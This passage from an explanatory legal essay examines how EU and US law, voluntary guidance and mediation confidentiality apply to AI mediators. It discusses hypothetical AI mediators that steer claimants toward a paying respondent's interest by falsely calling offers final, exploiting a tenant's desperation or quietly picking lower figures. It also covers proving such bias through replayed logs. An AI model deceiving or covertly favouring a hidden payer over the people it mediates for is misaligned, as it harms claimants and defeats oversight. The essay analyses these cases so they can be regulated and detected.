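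The rule may also not cover the mediators that most need regulating. The guidelines describe dispute resolution bodies as impartial and exclude AI that the parties use. A retailer that runs its own "resolution assistant" could argue that it isn't a dispute resolution body. Established institutions also want the rule narrowed. Their joint letter, in Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines*, asks the Commission to leave out bodies that only administer proceedings, including mediation.

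**The ban on manipulation** applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort a person's behaviour, appreciably impair that person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that aim for this effect as well as those that have it. A related ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

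A mediator could well break the first ban if it lies about a trial to make an injured person accept too little to cover their treatment. It might break the second if it times its offers for when a poor tenant is desperate. But proposing $72,000 instead of $80,000 would probably break neither, because the mediator has not lied and the claimant is better off than at trial. Much of what fails the working test is therefore still lawful under the Act.

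The Act's transparency rules require systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A mediator that disclosed this only when asked would now be taking a legal risk. The rules don't require it to disclose who is paying for it.

Consumer disputes have an additional safeguard in the 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer dispute resolution. According to the draft guidelines, the amendments cover automated tools that influence whether a dispute resolution body takes a case or how the case ends. The parties must be told about the tools and can ask for a human to review the outcome. The amendments apply even where the AI Act doesn't, but because they are part of a directive, they take effect through each country's own law.

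**Guidance** is broader but not binding. In 2026, the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR) and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) issued guidance for mediators, arbitrators, judges and lawyers who use AI. According to UMass Amherst's *UMass-Based Center Issues New Guidance on AI Use in Dispute Resolution*, it calls for consistent human oversight and clear disclosure of AI use, and includes a checklist for evaluating tools. It holds practitioners responsible for decisions they make with AI's help, which leaves a gap when the software is the mediator and no practitioner is in charge.

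The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the AAA-ICDR, have AI standards that they "encourage" others to apply. Under these standards, organisations that run proceedings should mitigate bias, keep human control over critical decisions, explain the choices they made in developing AI tools and keep assessing their vendors. Arbitrators and mediators should tell participants how AI informs their work and avoid relying too heavily on output from any one party or vendor. The standards don't cover who pays for the AI or who can write its instructions.

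The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and reflect the amendments that took effect in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes these amendments as giving businesses more time to meet the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Mediation | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
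| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Binding since 2 February 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Covered | Covered if people deal with the AI directly |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Usually outside | Usually inside, if the AI helps with facts or law |
| NCTDR and ICODR guidance | Voluntary | Covered | Covered |
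| AAA-ICDR standards | Voluntary | Covered | Covered |

A buyer can make the voluntary rules binding by writing them into the contract, but "mitigate bias" is too vague for that purpose. A court could enforce a clause that sets the largest acceptable shift in a payer swap and lets the buyer end the contract if the mediator exceeds it.

### When a court will set an agreement aside

A party who discovers the steering after signing can ask a court to set the agreement aside, which would reopen the dispute. American courts usually treat a mediated agreement as an ordinary contract, so the party must prove grounds such as fraud, misrepresentation or duress. Tetunic finds that challenges based on a mediator's misconduct rarely succeed.

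The leading case is *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine*, which a Florida appeals court decided in 2001. A wife sought to undo a divorce settlement reached in court-ordered mediation. By her account, the mediator warned that the court would have the couple's frozen embryos destroyed, and said she had no claim to her husband's pensions. She also said the mediator threatened to tell the judge she was to blame if the talks failed.

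Under the general rule, pressure from someone who didn't sign a contract doesn't undo it. The appeals court made an exception for mediators in court-ordered mediation, because they act as agents of the court. It told the trial court to decide whether the mediator had substantially violated the rules for mediators, and whether that misconduct had led to the settlement.

The trial court did not find misconduct that justified overturning the agreement. A disciplinary panel later reprimanded the mediator for giving an opinion on how the court would rule, but the agreement stood, and in 2008 a court ordered the woman to hand over the embryos. So an agreement may remain valid even when the mediator has broken the rules. The exception also covers only court-ordered mediation, so it wouldn't help a startup whose standard contract named an AI mediator.

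A party may have a better argument for setting an agreement aside if the payer was involved in the deception. In *Everett v. Morgan*, a Tennessee case from 2009, a man posing as a court-connected mediator persuaded a mother to dismiss her lawyer. He then told her that no court would award her more than $8,750 in unpaid child support. The father was his friend and knew about at least some of the deception, and the courts set the agreement aside for fraud.

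The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, takes a similar approach. If someone outside the contract used duress to make a party agree to it, that party can cancel unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the duress, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. The Restatement has a parallel rule for misrepresentation. An insurer that wrote a mediator's instructions could hardly claim it had no reason to know what they contained.

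Having a lawyer tends to weaken a party's challenge to a settlement. In *Chitkara v. New York Telephone* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a party whose lawyer was present could not rely on a mediator's prediction of a claim's value if the prediction rested on a fact they could readily verify. This reasoning fits an AI forecast poorly, because a lawyer can't readily verify a figure drawn from thousands of private files.

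Courts have also tolerated a good deal of pressure from mediators. In *Allen v. Leal*, the parents of a boy whom a police officer had shot dead said a mediator had forced them to settle. Their lawyer recalled the mediator telling them about 40 times that they had no chance. A Texas court enforced the agreement.

Two state statutes are better suited to steering by a mediator than general contract law is. Minnesota requires courts to set aside or reform a mediated agreement if a mediator's "evident partiality, corruption, or misconduct" prejudiced a party's rights. Virginia has a similar rule, under which a mediator commits misconduct by failing to tell the parties at the start that the mediator gives no legal advice, that an agreement may affect their rights, that they can consult a lawyer at any time, and that they should have a lawyer review any draft.

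Under any of these rules, a false claim that an offer is final is the easiest steering to challenge, because it misstates a fact. Choosing $72,000 from the range is the hardest, because the claimant would have to show partiality even though the mediator's statements were true and the offer was better than going to trial. An audit showing that the mediator on average favours whoever pays would help, but the claimant would still have to prove what happened in their own case.

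A sealed log could supply proof that the mediator favored the respondent because the respondent was paying it. Suppose an expert replays the claimant's case 100 times with the respondent as payer and 100 times with a court as payer. If the proposals average $72,000 and $80,000 respectively, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which is an estimate of what the claimant lost. A human mediator couldn't be tested this way. Courts haven't yet settled how much weight such a replay should carry, and the respondent would argue that the claimant might have rejected a different proposal or bargained differently.

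A party harmed by a biased neutral has a clearer remedy in arbitration than in mediation. The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award for an arbitrator's evident partiality, and the losing side never agreed to the result. A party who challenges a mediated settlement has signed it, and that signature is the other side's best defence.

### Confidentiality as a barrier to proof

Most American states protect what people say in mediation from use as evidence, so that they can speak freely. This protection can also hide a mediator's misconduct, because a party who knows exactly what the mediator did may still be unable to tell a court.

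California's law on mediation confidentiality is among the strictest. In *Amis v. Greenberg Traurig* (2015), a man sued his former law firm for malpractice and lost because he couldn't use evidence of what had happened in the mediation. The court sympathised but said that only the legislature could make an exception. A 2014 case under Wisconsin law involved a deaf man who had settled a claim of sexual abuse with the Archdiocese of Milwaukee without a lawyer. He said the archdiocese had misled him about how much it could pay and what it had paid other survivors. The court held that he couldn't use the mediation communications to prove it.

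Other states allow more evidence from the mediation when a party challenges the settlement. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that a minority of states have adopted, makes an exception to confidentiality for claims to cancel or change a mediated agreement. It doesn't force the mediator to give evidence about the communications in such a case, but a mediator who failed to disclose a conflict of interest loses that protection. Florida allows evidence on any legally recognised ground for cancelling a settlement, and Minnesota also has an exception for such challenges.

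The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as an individual, so it may not cover mediation run by an AI alone. What the parties tell the AI in confidence might then have no statutory protection, which would make it easier to prove that the AI steered them but riskier to confide in it. If the protection does apply, the decision to release the mediator's side of the record may belong to the provider, or even to a payer with good reason to refuse.

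Mediation confidentiality probably doesn't cover some of the best evidence, such as the payer's instructions, the training goal and the record of which models the payer rejected. These existed before the mediation began and weren't disclosed in confidence during it. In California and Florida, evidence otherwise open to discovery doesn't become secret just because someone used it in a mediation. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask for these documents first.

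The terms of appointment can have both parties agree in writing, before the first chat, that an expert may examine the log if either of them challenges the settlement. A court could receive the evidence in private. In *Olam v. Congress Mortgage* (1999), a federal judge in California heard the mediator's testimony in a closed session before deciding to unseal it. Some of these agreements may be unenforceable under local law, and parties will confide less if they expect an opponent to read the record. The expert can reduce this problem by keeping the private chats confidential and reporting only the average proposal with each payer and any false statements the mediator made.
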